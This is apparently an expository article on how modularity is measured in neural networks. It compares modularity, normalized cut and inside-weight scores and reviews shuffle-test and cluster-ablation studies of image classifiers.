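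Louvain determines the number of groups itself, whereas spectral clustering needs that number, *k*, in advance. But Louvain's result can depend on the order in which it visits the nodes. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), a guide for brain researchers, describes finding the best division as impossible in all but the most trivial cases, and shows how to combine the results of many runs into consensus clusters.

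### The inside-weight fraction *C*

Golechha and colleagues wanted a score they could also use as a training target, so they chose the simpler *C*, the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside the groups. In each layer of the six-unit network, the squared weights sum to 18 inside the groups and 2 outside them, so *C* is 18/20, or 0.9. A random division into *k* groups of equal size would be expected to score about 1/*k*, or 0.5 here.

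Squaring gives large weights extra influence. Without it, the inside share would be 6/8, or 0.75, the same as in the first part of *Q*. *C* can therefore be 0.9 even when a quarter of the connection strength crosses between the groups.

Golechha and colleagues rejected *Q* partly because they thought it required edges to be either present or absent, but it also works for weighted graphs, as the six-unit example shows. Their stronger reasons were that they wanted large weights between groups to count disproportionately and did not want positive and negative weights to cancel out.

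Their method sorts the rows and columns of a weight matrix into groups using a version of spectral clustering. It scales the entries by the row and column totals, computes the leading singular vectors, which are used in place of eigenvectors for such a matrix, and runs k-means separately on the rows and columns. For an image classifier trained in the standard way, the best two groups had a *C* of about 0.6, not far above the chance level of 0.5.

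Unlike *Q*, *C* does not correct for uneven group sizes. If one group contains 90 percent of the neurons on each side of a layer and the other contains 10 percent, random weights give an expected *C* of 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The chance level of 1/*k* applies only to equal groups, so a high *C* for unequal groups may be close to what random weights would give.

### Comparing the three scores

Scoring several divisions of the six-unit network makes the differences clearer. *C* here covers both layers together.

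| Division | Cut | n-cut | *Q* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *c*, *e*} and {*b*, *d*, *f*} | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*, *e*, *f*} | 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| {*a*} and the other five units | 4 | 1.14 | −0.03 | 0.75 |
| All six units together | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Leaving the network undivided gives the best possible n-cut and *C* but a *Q* of zero, so an algorithm can use *Q* to choose the number of groups. Isolating *a* scores poorly on *Q* and the n-cut but still gives a fairly high *C*, 0.75, because nearly all the neurons are in one group.

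The n-cut and *Q* are closely related. Suppose a group has a share *p* of the graph's total volume, and a share *s* of its own volume leaves it. Then *p*(1 − *s*) of all edge strength lies inside the group, and the share expected by chance is *p*². Adding this up over all the groups gives:

*Q* = 1 − Σ*ps* − Σ*p*²

If the *k* groups have equal volumes, every *p* is 1/*k*. The leaving shares add up to the n-cut, so the formula becomes:

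*Q* = 1 − (n-cut)/*k* − 1/*k*

For the two chains this is 1 − 0.25 − 0.5, or 0.25, as before. The formula allows rough comparisons between papers that use different scores. For *k* equal groups, *Q* cannot exceed 1 − 1/*k*, so two equal groups score at most 0.5, even if no edges connect them. A *Q* of 0.4 means that an average of 10 percent of a group's edge strength goes to other groups if there are two equal groups, but 35 percent if there are four.

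When the groups have different volumes, *Q* and the n-cut can differ widely, because *Q* weights each group by its volume and the n-cut counts every group equally. *C* can't be converted into either score, because squaring the weights discards information needed to compute them.

### The choice of *k* and tiny groups

An n-cut is hard to interpret without the number of groups. Filan and colleagues used several values of *k* to cluster the same kind of pruned MLP, trained without dropout on MNIST handwritten digits. The n-cuts below are averages over ten networks. The *Q* values come from the formula above, which assumes equal volumes.

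| Groups | n-cut | n-cut divided by *k* | Approximate *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 4.56 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 7.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The networks are comparable, but the n-cut more than triples from the first row to the last, mostly because there are more groups to add up. The choice of *k* can also change the conclusion. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, most of these networks divided better than shuffled copies of themselves, but with 2 groups, none did so by a statistically significant margin. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any *k* that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons.

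A common way to choose *k* is to look for a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues. Lee and colleagues proved a result that partly supports this practice. In the six-unit network, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 2. The gaps after the first and second are equal, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between one group and two.

In *GANC*, Tabatabaei, Coates and Rabbat (2011) propose looking for the value of *k* after which the best n-cut starts to rise much faster. The best n-cuts for one, two, three and four groups in the six-unit network are 0, 0.5, 1.75 and 3. The best n-cut rises by 0.5 from one group to two and by 1.25 at each of the next two steps, so this rule selects two groups.

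Dividing by volume discourages cutting off a well-connected node, but not a small group that has almost no outside connections. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero from networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, apparently because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest. They discarded these networks and trained new ones because they believed the scores did not reflect how clusterable most of the network was.

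Suppose a network has 11 tiny groups with no outside connections, each with 0.1 percent of the total volume, and the rest of the network is one thoroughly mixed group. With *k* set to 12, the n-cut is 0, the best possible score, while *Q* is only about 0.02. Comparing the volumes of the groups, or computing *Q* alongside the n-cut, would show that one group holds almost all of the volume.

### Small groups that *Q* cannot separate

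Maximizing *Q* can also miss groups that are obvious to the eye. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, imagine a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes that all connect to each other, and a single edge joins it to the next group in the ring. Keeping the groups separate gives a *Q* of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs gives 0.888. An algorithm that successfully maximizes *Q* would therefore return the wrong groups.

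The chance term causes this. Each group has a volume of 22 and the whole graph has a volume of 660, so random reconnection would put 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73, edges between two given groups. One edge joins neighbouring groups in the ring, which is more than expected, so merging them raises *Q*. As a graph grows, the expected number shrinks, until even one edge between two groups is enough for merging them to raise *Q*.

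For a graph with *L* edges of equal strength, groups with fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal edges are at risk of being merged, even if only single edges connect them to each other and to the rest of the graph. For a pruned MLP with 40,000 edges, the limit would be about 141 if all the edges were equally strong. Groups with more connections between them are at risk at much larger sizes, up to a quarter of the graph's edges.

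Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, show that this limit does not apply to some weighted graphs. When they replaced the single edges around the ring with very weak edges between every pair of groups, keeping the total strength the same, merging groups no longer raised *Q*. A dense network, whose weights are spread over many pairs of neurons, may be closer to this case than to the ring. Heavy pruning would make a network more like the ring.

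Some versions of *Q* have an adjustable resolution that lets researchers look for smaller or larger groups. This does not reliably solve the problem, because a setting fine enough to separate small groups may also break up large ones. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) tested such versions on realistic artificial graphs with known groups, and often no setting recovered those groups.

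### High scores in random graphs

A high *Q* does not prove that a graph has real groups. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, found that even purely random graphs can have a *Q* above 0.3 or 0.4. Fortunato and Barthélemy later mentioned a common rule of thumb that treats values above that level as a clear sign of modules.

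They give the example of a graph with 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2 percent chance of an edge, for about 400 edges in total. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups puts about 8 edges inside each group. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some fit this graph's chance pattern of edges very well, and one can typically find a division with about 36 edges inside each group. That puts 63 percent of the edges inside the groups, for a *Q* of about 0.49, nearly twice the score of the six-unit network.

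The chance term in *Q* does not prevent this, because it corrects for what a given division would score on a randomly reconnected graph, but not for the search through a huge number of divisions to find the best one. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers must always compare *Q* with the highest *Q* found in random graphs. The same argument applies to the n-cut, since spectral clustering searches for a division with a low n-cut.

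In large random graphs, the best *Q* falls as the average number of edges per node rises, so sparse graphs are the most prone to spurious groups. Pruning makes a neural network's graph sparse, so a pruned network could score better than its unpruned version just because it has fewer edges. A fair comparison therefore needs random graphs that are equally sparse.

### Many divisions with nearly the same score

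Even when real groups exist and the score is well above chance, the list of each group's members may be unreliable. Good and colleagues considered a graph with *k* groups of about equal volume and few edges between them. Merging two of the groups lowers *Q* by at most 2/*k*². With 20 groups, that is 0.005, which an approximate algorithm could easily miss.

There are also many such alternatives. If the 20 groups form a chain, with one edge between each group and the next, there are 2¹⁹, or more than 500,000, ways to merge neighbours into larger groups. More connections between the groups allow even more combinations, so finding the best division can become harder as a graph becomes more modular.

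In three real metabolic networks, Good and colleagues found that high-scoring divisions of the same network disagreed about many things, including the membership of the largest groups and the distribution of group sizes, although they agreed on others. The researchers expect methods that don't use *Q* to behave similarly.

For neural networks, the score is therefore often more trustworthy than the groups. Two runs might both give a network a *Q* of 0.4 but assign many neurons to different groups. A researcher who then switches off one group to learn what it does is testing only one of many divisions that score about equally well. If another of these divisions gives a different result, the experiment is weak evidence about the network's organization. Neurons that stay together across many high-scoring divisions are safer to interpret as a group.

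Good and colleagues also found that the highest possible *Q* depends strongly on the network's size and number of modules, so a large network can have a higher *Q* than a small one without being more modular.

### Groups that share a pattern of connections

All the scores so far are based on connections between units in the same group. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) argue that this is a poor fit for layered networks, because units in the same layer never connect directly. They instead group units that have similar connections to the layers before and after.

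The objection is strongest for groups within a single layer. Spectral clustering works on the six-unit network because a cluster such as {*a*, *c*, *e*} extends through several layers and can have strong internal connections. But suppose half the units in a layer receive input from the left side of an image and half from the right, and all of them send output to every unit in the next layer. Watanabe and colleagues' approach could easily separate the two halves by their inputs, while a division based on direct connections would cut many strong edges.

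The method first counts two units as connected only if the absolute value of the weight between them exceeds a threshold. It then assumes that each group in a layer has its own probabilities of connecting to each unit in the previous and next layers. The expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each unit is to belong to each group, given the current probabilities, and updating the probabilities from those estimates. When the estimates settle, the method assigns each unit to its most likely group. Finally, it draws a single connection between two groups if enough of their units connect, which gives a simplified diagram of the whole network.

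The threshold can change which units are grouped together. In the six-unit network, a threshold of 2 keeps only the strong edges, so *c* and *d* have no connections in common and belong in separate groups. A threshold of 0.5 keeps every edge, so *c* and *d* have identical connections and there is no basis for separating them.

Watanabe and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero, which makes the patterns clearer. In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), they trained a network on artificial data generated by three independent smaller networks, and each group their method found corresponded to one of the three. This shows that the method can recover separate parts when they exist, but the data were unusually favourable because the three problems were unconnected.

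Units that share a pattern of connections are similar to each other, and may even be interchangeable, but they need not form a part that works on its own. For example, two receptionists at different branches of a company may call the same kinds of people but never each other, so they have the same role without working together. Structural modularity is about groups with strong internal connections, though a shared pattern may be a better clue to what the units in one layer do.

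### No method is right for every graph

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) proved in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that no algorithm can find the right groups in every graph. Different sets of groups can give rise to the same graph. An algorithm that is given only the edges must return the same answer in each case, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

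A "no free lunch" theorem for dividing graphs into groups implies that no algorithm is optimal for all possible tasks. An algorithm that does better on one kind of graph has to do worse on others. Trained neural networks are a small and unusual part of all possible graphs, though, so a method whose assumptions fit them could still do much better on them than other methods. Showing that fit requires evidence from neural networks, and success on social or metabolic networks is not enough.

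Peel and colleagues also warn against treating known labels as the correct groups. Researchers often judge an algorithm by whether its groups match a recorded property of the nodes, such as each person's department in a social network. If the groups do not match, the algorithm may have failed, but the graph may also be organized around a different property. A mismatch between clusters of neurons and the categories a researcher has in mind, such as the ten digits, is ambiguous in the same way. The network may have no separate parts, the clustering may have missed them, or the parts may do jobs that the researcher did not test for.

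## Image classifiers compared with chance

An n-cut of 8.9 is hard to interpret without knowing the n-cut of a network that has no special organization. In a 2021 study that Filan later included in his thesis, he and his colleagues compared trained image classifiers with two kinds of random network. Absolute clusterability is the n-cut itself, where lower means more clusterable, and they compared it with that of the same architecture before training, when the weights are random. Relative clusterability is the n-cut measured against shuffled copies of the trained network.

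A network can become easier to divide without dividing any better than its shuffled copies. Training and pruning change each layer's mix of strong and weak weights, and a layer with a few strong weights and many zeros is easier to divide than a layer of similar weights, even if the strong ones are in random places. A shuffled copy has the same mix in each layer, so if the trained network divides better than its copies, the reason must be how its weights are arranged.

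### What a shuffle keeps and destroys

Filan and colleagues shuffle an MLP by moving the entries of each weight matrix to random positions within that matrix. The shuffled copy has the same layer sizes and the same weights, including the zeros, but training no longer determines which units each weight connects. They then run the clustering algorithm afresh on the copy, so both networks benefit equally from the search for a good division. Guimerà and colleagues had called for this kind of comparison. In a convolutional network, the shuffle moves whole kernel slices between pairs of channels and keeps the weights inside each slice together.

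The six-unit network is small enough to list every shuffle. Each layer has two weights of 3 and two of 1, which can go in six arrangements, so there are 36 equally likely shuffled copies. None has an n-cut below the original's 0.50, but six equal it, so a random copy does as well as the original one time in six. Four of the six consist of two strong chains. In the other two, both inputs connect strongly to one hidden unit and both outputs connect strongly to the other, which also makes two neat groups. Chance matches the original's score too often in such a small network for the score to count as evidence, even though the two chains are easy to see.

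That one in six is a p-value, the probability that a random copy scores at least as well as the real network. Larger networks have too many arrangements to list, so Filan and colleagues drew 50 shuffles per network. If training had no effect on where the weights go, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the 51 arrangements, and its chance of having the lowest n-cut would be 1/51, or about 0.02. This is the smallest p-value that 50 shuffles can give, however far the network's n-cut falls below theirs. With 100 shuffles the minimum is about 0.01, and with 320 about 0.003. Luck is not a plausible explanation when all five networks trained in the same way have lower n-cuts than all their shuffles.

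Shuffling also changes each unit's total connection strength, or degree. In the six-unit network, both inputs have degree 4, but a shuffle that gives both of the first layer's strong weights to *a* leaves *a* with degree 6 and *b* with degree 2. In a large trained network, some units may have much stronger connections than others in the same layer, and shuffling usually evens them out. A trained network could therefore score as more clusterable than its shuffled copies partly because training concentrated strength in certain units, and not because it sorted units into groups. *The perplexing “connected cluster axiom”* explains that network scientists more often use the configuration model, the random graph that preserves each unit's degree and gives the chance term in *Q*.

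Filan and colleagues did not run that comparison, but they did try a stricter shuffle on pruned MLPs. It rearranges the non-zero weights among the positions they already occupy, so each unit keeps its number of connections but not their total strength. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these shuffled copies. The copies in turn had lower n-cuts than ordinary shuffles, and the difference was large with dropout. Pruning had evidently left connections in places that make the network easier to divide, and the strengths of those connections made it easier still. Some of the effect of strength could still come from differences in total strength between units.

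### Small MLPs

For the main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 units. They trained the networks for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then for 20 more while pruning raised the share of zero weights from 50 to 90 percent. The images came from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing. Test accuracy was about 98 percent on the digits and 87 to 89 percent on the clothing.

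On each dataset, the researchers trained five networks in each of four ways: with no regularization, with dropout, with an L1 penalty on the sum of absolute weights, and with an L2 penalty on the sum of squared weights. They measured every network before and after pruning and looked for 12 groups. Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. After training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cuts averaged 8.88 without dropout and 8.35 with it. Networks trained without an L1 or L2 penalty reliably had lower n-cuts than all 50 of their shuffled versions.

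Most of the fall in n-cut in the networks trained without dropout came from the distribution of weights. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that untrained networks scored between 2.30 and 2.45, trained and pruned MNIST networks averaged 2.00, and copies of the trained networks with their weights shuffled averaged 2.04. Shuffling therefore preserved about nine tenths of the drop. With dropout, the trained networks averaged 1.84 and their shuffled copies 2.04, so the distribution of weights accounts for a little over 60 percent of the drop.

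The preprint reports that dropout unexpectedly made networks easier to divide into clusters. Because dropout may switch off any unit at any moment, it should encourage a unit to spread its weight over many units in the previous layer, which one might expect to make the network harder to divide. The preprint leaves the reason for the result as an open question.

The L1 and L2 penalties had inconsistent effects. Before pruning, both lowered the n-cut but made the networks less clusterable relative to their shuffled versions, which suggests that the penalties acted mainly by changing the distribution of weights. After pruning, neither penalty lowered the n-cut, and networks trained with L1 and then pruned were no more clusterable than untrained ones. The L2 averages exclude the discarded runs with near-zero n-cuts, so they don't represent all the networks trained.

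Clusterability also depends on the training images. The preprint includes MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Without dropout, only 1 of 10 networks was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffles, and 5 were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, 9 of 10 were more clusterable than all their shuffles. These networks classified only about 42 percent of test images correctly, so they may not be typical of networks that have learned their task well.

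When each network was split into two groups, none of the 40 pruned networks trained on digits or clothing scored better than all of its shuffled versions. Lower scores are better. On MNIST without dropout, the trained networks averaged 0.333 and the shuffled ones 0.330. On MNIST with dropout, the trained networks did clearly worse than the shuffled ones, averaging 0.332 compared with 0.323.

The layered structure of the networks is a likely explanation. Suppose one group contains the inputs and the first hidden layer, and the other contains everything else. If the average edge strength is the same in every layer, this division has an n-cut of 0.34, very close to the measured values. A shuffle moves weights only within a layer, so it doesn't change the total strength between two layers or the n-cut of this division. If spectral clustering cuts both the trained network and its shuffled copies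 between the same two layers, their n-cuts will be the same and the test will find no difference. Layers also affect other algorithms. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that the Louvain algorithm, applied to MLPs, tends to return groups that span too few layers to follow the flow of information through the network.

### A reliable difference can be a small one

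Filan and colleagues also clustered ten networks of each kind into seven groups and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies of itself. Each of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by seven, which gives the average share of a group's edge strength that leaves the group.

| Training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled | Gap in standard deviations |
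|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.556 | 4.710 | 65% | 67% | 6 |
| MNIST, dropout | 4.222 | 4.712 | 60% | 67% | 21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.351 | 4.613 | 62% | 66% | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 4.079 | 4.663 | 58% | 67% | 20 |

In the first row, the trained networks' n-cuts are six standard deviations below those of their shuffled copies, which practically rules out chance. But the difference is only about two percentage points of edge strength. Such a small difference is significant because the copies' n-cuts vary so little, with a standard deviation of only 0.026. A pruned network has about 40,000 edges, and when that many weights are placed at random, their effects on the n-cut largely average out. Shuffled copies of larger networks should usually vary even less, which makes significance easier to reach and less informative about how separate the groups are.

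The MNIST networks without dropout are about 3 percent of the way from the shuffles to complete separation, where no edge strength would leave a group. The Fashion-MNIST networks with dropout are about 12 percent of the way. Even in the most clusterable row, more than half of an average group's connection strength goes to other groups, and studying one group by itself would ignore that part.

The results therefore support the claim that training makes weights more clusterable than expected by chance, but not that these networks are modular in the ordinary sense of having parts that work largely on their own. The preprint has "surprisingly modular" in its title, but its text describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The later title, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, fits the evidence better.

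### Datasets that should reward separation

If clusters arise because parts of a network compute different things independently, a task that splits into independent parts should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues built several datasets to test this.

The images in "MNIST-halves" show two digits side by side, each squeezed to half its width. In the "same" version, both digits belong to the same class, which is the label. In the "diff" version, the two digits are chosen independently and the label is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 next to an 8 has the label 5. A network for the "diff" version must recognize both digits, but separate groups of neurons can process them without sharing information until the end. The researchers made the same pair of datasets from the clothing images, with class numbers in place of digits. The "diff" versions were harder, with test accuracies of 92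 percent against 99 for digits and about 72 percent against 93 or 94 for clothing.

Networks trained on the "diff" versions stood out more from their shuffles than those trained on the "same" versions, as predicted, but their n-cuts were no lower. This can happen because each network is compared with shuffles of its own weights. Training on the "diff" versions seems to have produced weights that are harder to divide when placed at random, but also to have arranged them better, which offset the difficulty. The experiment measured only the scores, not whether the clusters corresponded to the left and right images.

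Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image, and pooling discards much of the information about position, so Filan and colleagues instead put the two images in separate input channels, like the red and green layers of a colour photograph. On these "stack" datasets, the "diff" networks were somewhat more clusterable than the "same" networks by both measures.

Networks trained on a mixture of MNIST and LINES, a dataset of vertical white lines on a black background labeled by the number of lines, had average n-cuts between those of networks trained on each dataset alone. If different regions of a network specialized in different kinds of input, the mixture should have produced lower n-cuts than either dataset alone. Without dropout, the n-cuts averaged 8.88 for MNIST, 7.36 for LINES, 7.96 when every class contained both kinds of image, and 8.26 when lines and digits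 had separate classes. Results with dropout followed the same order, although those networks had learned LINES badly, with 91 percent accuracy on the training images and 30 percent on new ones.

The largest gaps came from a task without images. The network received two numbers, *x* and *y*, and had to compute 512 polynomials, which were all the sums of subsets of nine terms such as *x*², *xy* and *x*²*y*². Each non-constant term appears in 256 of the outputs, and some terms can be built from others, so it would make sense for a network to compute the terms in separate places and combine them at the end. After pruning, networks trained without a penalty had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffles. This means that 67 percent of edge strength left the average group, compared with 78 percent in the shuffles. With an L1 penalty, the figures were 56 and 71 percent, but the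 test error was about eight times higher.

The gap is several times larger for the polynomial network than for the digit network without dropout, which fits the idea that reusable sub-problems encourage clusters. But the polynomial network also has 2 inputs and 512 outputs, while the digit network has 784 and 10, so the task may not be the only cause. Filan calls the dataset experiments ambiguous overall and says no simple theory predicts their results.

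Later work suggests that a divisible task may not be enough to make a network modular. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, small networks learned four independent functions of separate inputs, a much cleaner split than two squeezed digits. Their connections became modular when the researchers added noise that grew with a neuron's activity, but not when the noise had a constant size.

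### Images of noise with random labels

Repeated small weight updates might also produce clusters whatever the data. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained the same MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels, which have no pattern to learn, so a network can succeed only by memorizing each image.

With 60,000 such images, the networks could not do even that, and their training accuracy stayed at 10 percent, the level of guessing. Before pruning, their n-cuts averaged about 10.3, no lower than in untrained networks. Pruning reduced the average to 9.34, but the shuffles averaged 9.33, and none of the 20 networks, half of them trained with dropout, had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 20 made no difference. Weight updates alone evidently do not make a network clusterable, and pruning alone does not make it more clusterable than its shuffles.

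The researchers then made memorization possible by using only 3,000 images, keeping them in a fixed order and training for longer. Without dropout, all ten networks learned every label. They averaged 8.75 after pruning, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles, and each scored better than all 50 of its shuffled copies. With dropout, average accuracy on the training set was only 21 percent, and 6 of 10 networks passed. Dropout made networks more clusterable when they were trained on real images, but not when it hindered learning.

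Filan concludes that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorizing, not of the training procedure itself. Networks that memorized noise had slightly lower n-cuts than networks that learned to recognize digits, whose n-cuts averaged 8.88. The dataset size and length of training also differed, so this small difference may not mean much. But noise has no strokes, shapes or natural sub-problems, and the networks that memorized it still had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions. Passing the shuffle test is therefore weak evidence that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

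### Convolutional networks

Filan and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with three layers of 64 channels on the digits and clothing. Before training, its n-cuts were between 10.90 and 10.95. In a graph with no structure, each of 12 equal groups would send 11/12 of its edge strength to the others, for an n-cut of 11, so the network starts out almost perfectly mixed.

Training nearly always lowered the n-cut, but unlike in MLPs, pruning did not help the networks achieve lower n-cuts than their shuffles. The effects of the penalties also differed from those in MLPs. L1 lowered the n-cut without improving the comparison with shuffles. Before pruning, L2 improved both, whereas in MLPs it had made the comparison worse. After pruning, the L2 networks were not reliably more clusterable than untrained ones.

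For a harder test, the researchers trained a version of VGG-16, a much deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in colour. It reached 86 to 91 percent accuracy. Untrained copies already had n-cuts between 8.45 and 8.63, far below those of the small network. This is probably because a group in a deep network can consist of several neighbouring layers, so that only the edges at its two ends leave the group. Absolute n-cuts from different architectures are therefore not comparable, but a network can be compared with its own shuffles because they have the same layers.

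Most of the VGG networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. The exceptions were trained with both dropout and pruning, with or without an L2 penalty. Unpruned networks were no more clusterable than before training. Filan points out that dropout is standard for such networks but pruning is not, so one would not expect a VGG trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way to be unusually clusterable.

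Results were more positive for six larger networks: VGG-16, VGG-19, three ResNets and Inception-V3. The researchers downloaded published weights for these models, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared each model with 100 shuffled versions of itself. All six were more clusterable than chance without extra pruning, the ResNets most clearly.

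It is unclear why VGG networks passed the test on ImageNet when most of those trained on CIFAR-10 failed. The ImageNet models had far more data and more classes to learn, and their larger graphs probably made small differences easier to detect. The experiment also used only one trained copy of each model, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. For the MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, the result had varied a great deal.

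### Measurements since 2021

The ImageNet models are designs from 2014 to 2016, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the shuffle test on them or on newer dense vision networks. Two recent papers are related but do not run this test. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports the modularity of ResNet-50, but its graphs connect image classes that the network confuses with each other, not units. In *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, Arya and Lee (2026) divided the connections of CIFAR-10 classifiers into communities before training, so the groups are part of the design.

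The closest later measurement comes from Golechha and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 classifier had an inside-weight fraction of about 0.6 for two groups, compared with a chance level of 0.5. That chance level doesn't account for the algorithm's search for a good division. Shuffled weights clustered the same way would probably also score somewhat above 0.5, so training may explain less of the 0.6 than it seems to.

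## What happens when a cluster is removed

The clusters in trained image classifiers are often only slightly better separated than those in shuffled copies, but they might still do different jobs. Hod and colleagues tested this by removing pieces of clusters and measuring the damage. Removing any large group of neurons does some damage, so they compared each piece with random groups of the same size.

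### The procedure

Their starting point was an idealized modular network. The overall task requires several sub-tasks, only one group of neurons performs each sub-task, and each group performs only one. Removing a group from such a network should hurt performance, because nothing else can do its job, and the neurons within a group should respond to related features of the input. Hod and colleagues call the first property importance and the second coherence. Their test has five steps:

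1. Divide the network's graph into 16 clusters, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, using spectral clustering.
2. Cut each cluster by layer, so that a cluster spanning four layers becomes four pieces. Skip pieces that consist of one neuron or a whole layer.
3. Remove one piece by setting all the weights into and out of its neurons to zero, then measure the network's accuracy on test images.
4. Do the same with 19 random groups of equally many neurons from the same layer.
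5. Rank the piece among these 20 groups, and combine the ranks of all the pieces in the network.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* had already divided clusters by layer, because whole clusters are so large that removing any group of that size does serious damage, and because early layers represent different things from late ones. The drawback is that the test never removes a whole cluster as the algorithm found it.

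Importance is the accuracy lost. If removing a piece lowers accuracy from 98 to 95 percent, its importance is 3 percentage points.

Hod and colleagues measured coherence in three ways. The first is the class range, the largest loss of accuracy on any class minus the smallest. Removing neurons that only help to recognize sevens should greatly reduce accuracy on sevens but not on other digits, which gives a large range. The second is the visualization score. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of a synthetic image to excite the whole group as strongly as possible, and the score is the total activation it reaches. One image can strongly excite many neurons if they detect related features, but not if they respond to conflicting ones. For the third, they fed this image to the network and checked whether the output pointed clearly to one class.

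### Two summaries that can disagree

The Fisher statistic summarizes the ranks by averaging −ln *p* over all the pieces, where *p* is a piece's percentile. If removing a piece does more damage than removing any of the 19 random groups, its percentile is 0.025. If it does less damage than any of them, its percentile is 0.975. If the clusters were no different from random groups, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and the statistic's expected value would be 0.98. Its maximum is 3.69, when every piece ranks first for damage.

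Each piece gets a score that compares the damage from removing it, *x*, with the average damage from removing its random groups, *μ*. The score is 2*x*/(*x* + *μ*), which is 0 for no damage, 1 for average damage and 1.33 for twice the average, and never exceeds 2. The effect measure is the mean score of all the pieces.

The logarithm gives first-place ranks far more influence than last-place ranks. Suppose half the groups rank first and do twice the average damage, while the other half rank last and do none. The Fisher statistic is then 1.86, well above chance, but the effect measure is only 0.67. Some of the groups are unusually important, even though the average group is no more important than a random one.

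Hod and colleagues treat 1 as the dividing line for the effect measure, but random groups tend to score below 1. Damage above the average raises the score less than an equal shortfall lowers it, so the average score falls when damage varies between groups. If half of all random groups did no damage and the other half did twice the average damage, their average score would be 0.67. An effect measure above 1 is therefore good evidence of importance, but one below 1 may only mean that damage varies a lot.

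### What the tests found

The table gives the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. Each cell has the Fisher statistic first and the effect measure second.

| Network and training images | Importance | Class range | Visualization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
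| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 1.72 / 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 / 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.13 / 0.96 | – |

All five Fisher statistics for importance are significantly above chance, but the effect measures vary. By this measure, removing a piece does about 28 percent more damage than removing a random group in the MLP, and about 50 percent more in VGG-16. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, it does about half as much damage as removing a random group, so the important pieces there are exceptions. Results for this network were similar with 8, 12 or 16 clusters.

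The CIFAR-10 result also shows that some clusters can evidently matter even when the network as a whole is not unusually clusterable. Hod and colleagues trained these networks with dropout and an L2 penalty and mention no pruning. In the earlier shuffle tests, VGGs trained that way were no more clusterable than chance. Spectral clustering returns groups even for networks like these.

The groups were often coherent in terms of input features but rarely in terms of classes. Across all four ways of clustering each network, 15 of the 20 tests of the visualization score were significant, compared with 6 of the 40 class-based tests. In VGG-16, removing a cluster piece spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did. This is evidence against a division of labour by class, but not against other divisions. For example, a group that detects curves would help the network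 recognize many digits, so removing it might reduce accuracy on all of them.

One demonstration comes closer to identifying what a cluster does. Hod and colleagues trained MLPs on the side-by-side digits described earlier, where the label is the last digit of the sum, and examined the clusters in the first layer. Almost all of them responded mainly to one half of the image, more clearly than random groups did. But first-layer neurons connect directly to the pixels, so a cluster built around pixels on the left will naturally include neurons that take input from the left. The demonstration doesn't show whether the two digits stay separate in later layers.

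Activation clusters and weight clusters did about equally well overall. They differed most clearly in the visualization score for the CIFAR-10 networks, where activation clusters had Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for weight clusters. Part of this advantage is almost automatic, because neurons that respond to the same images should be easier to excite with a single image.

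### A crucial group or a few crucial neurons

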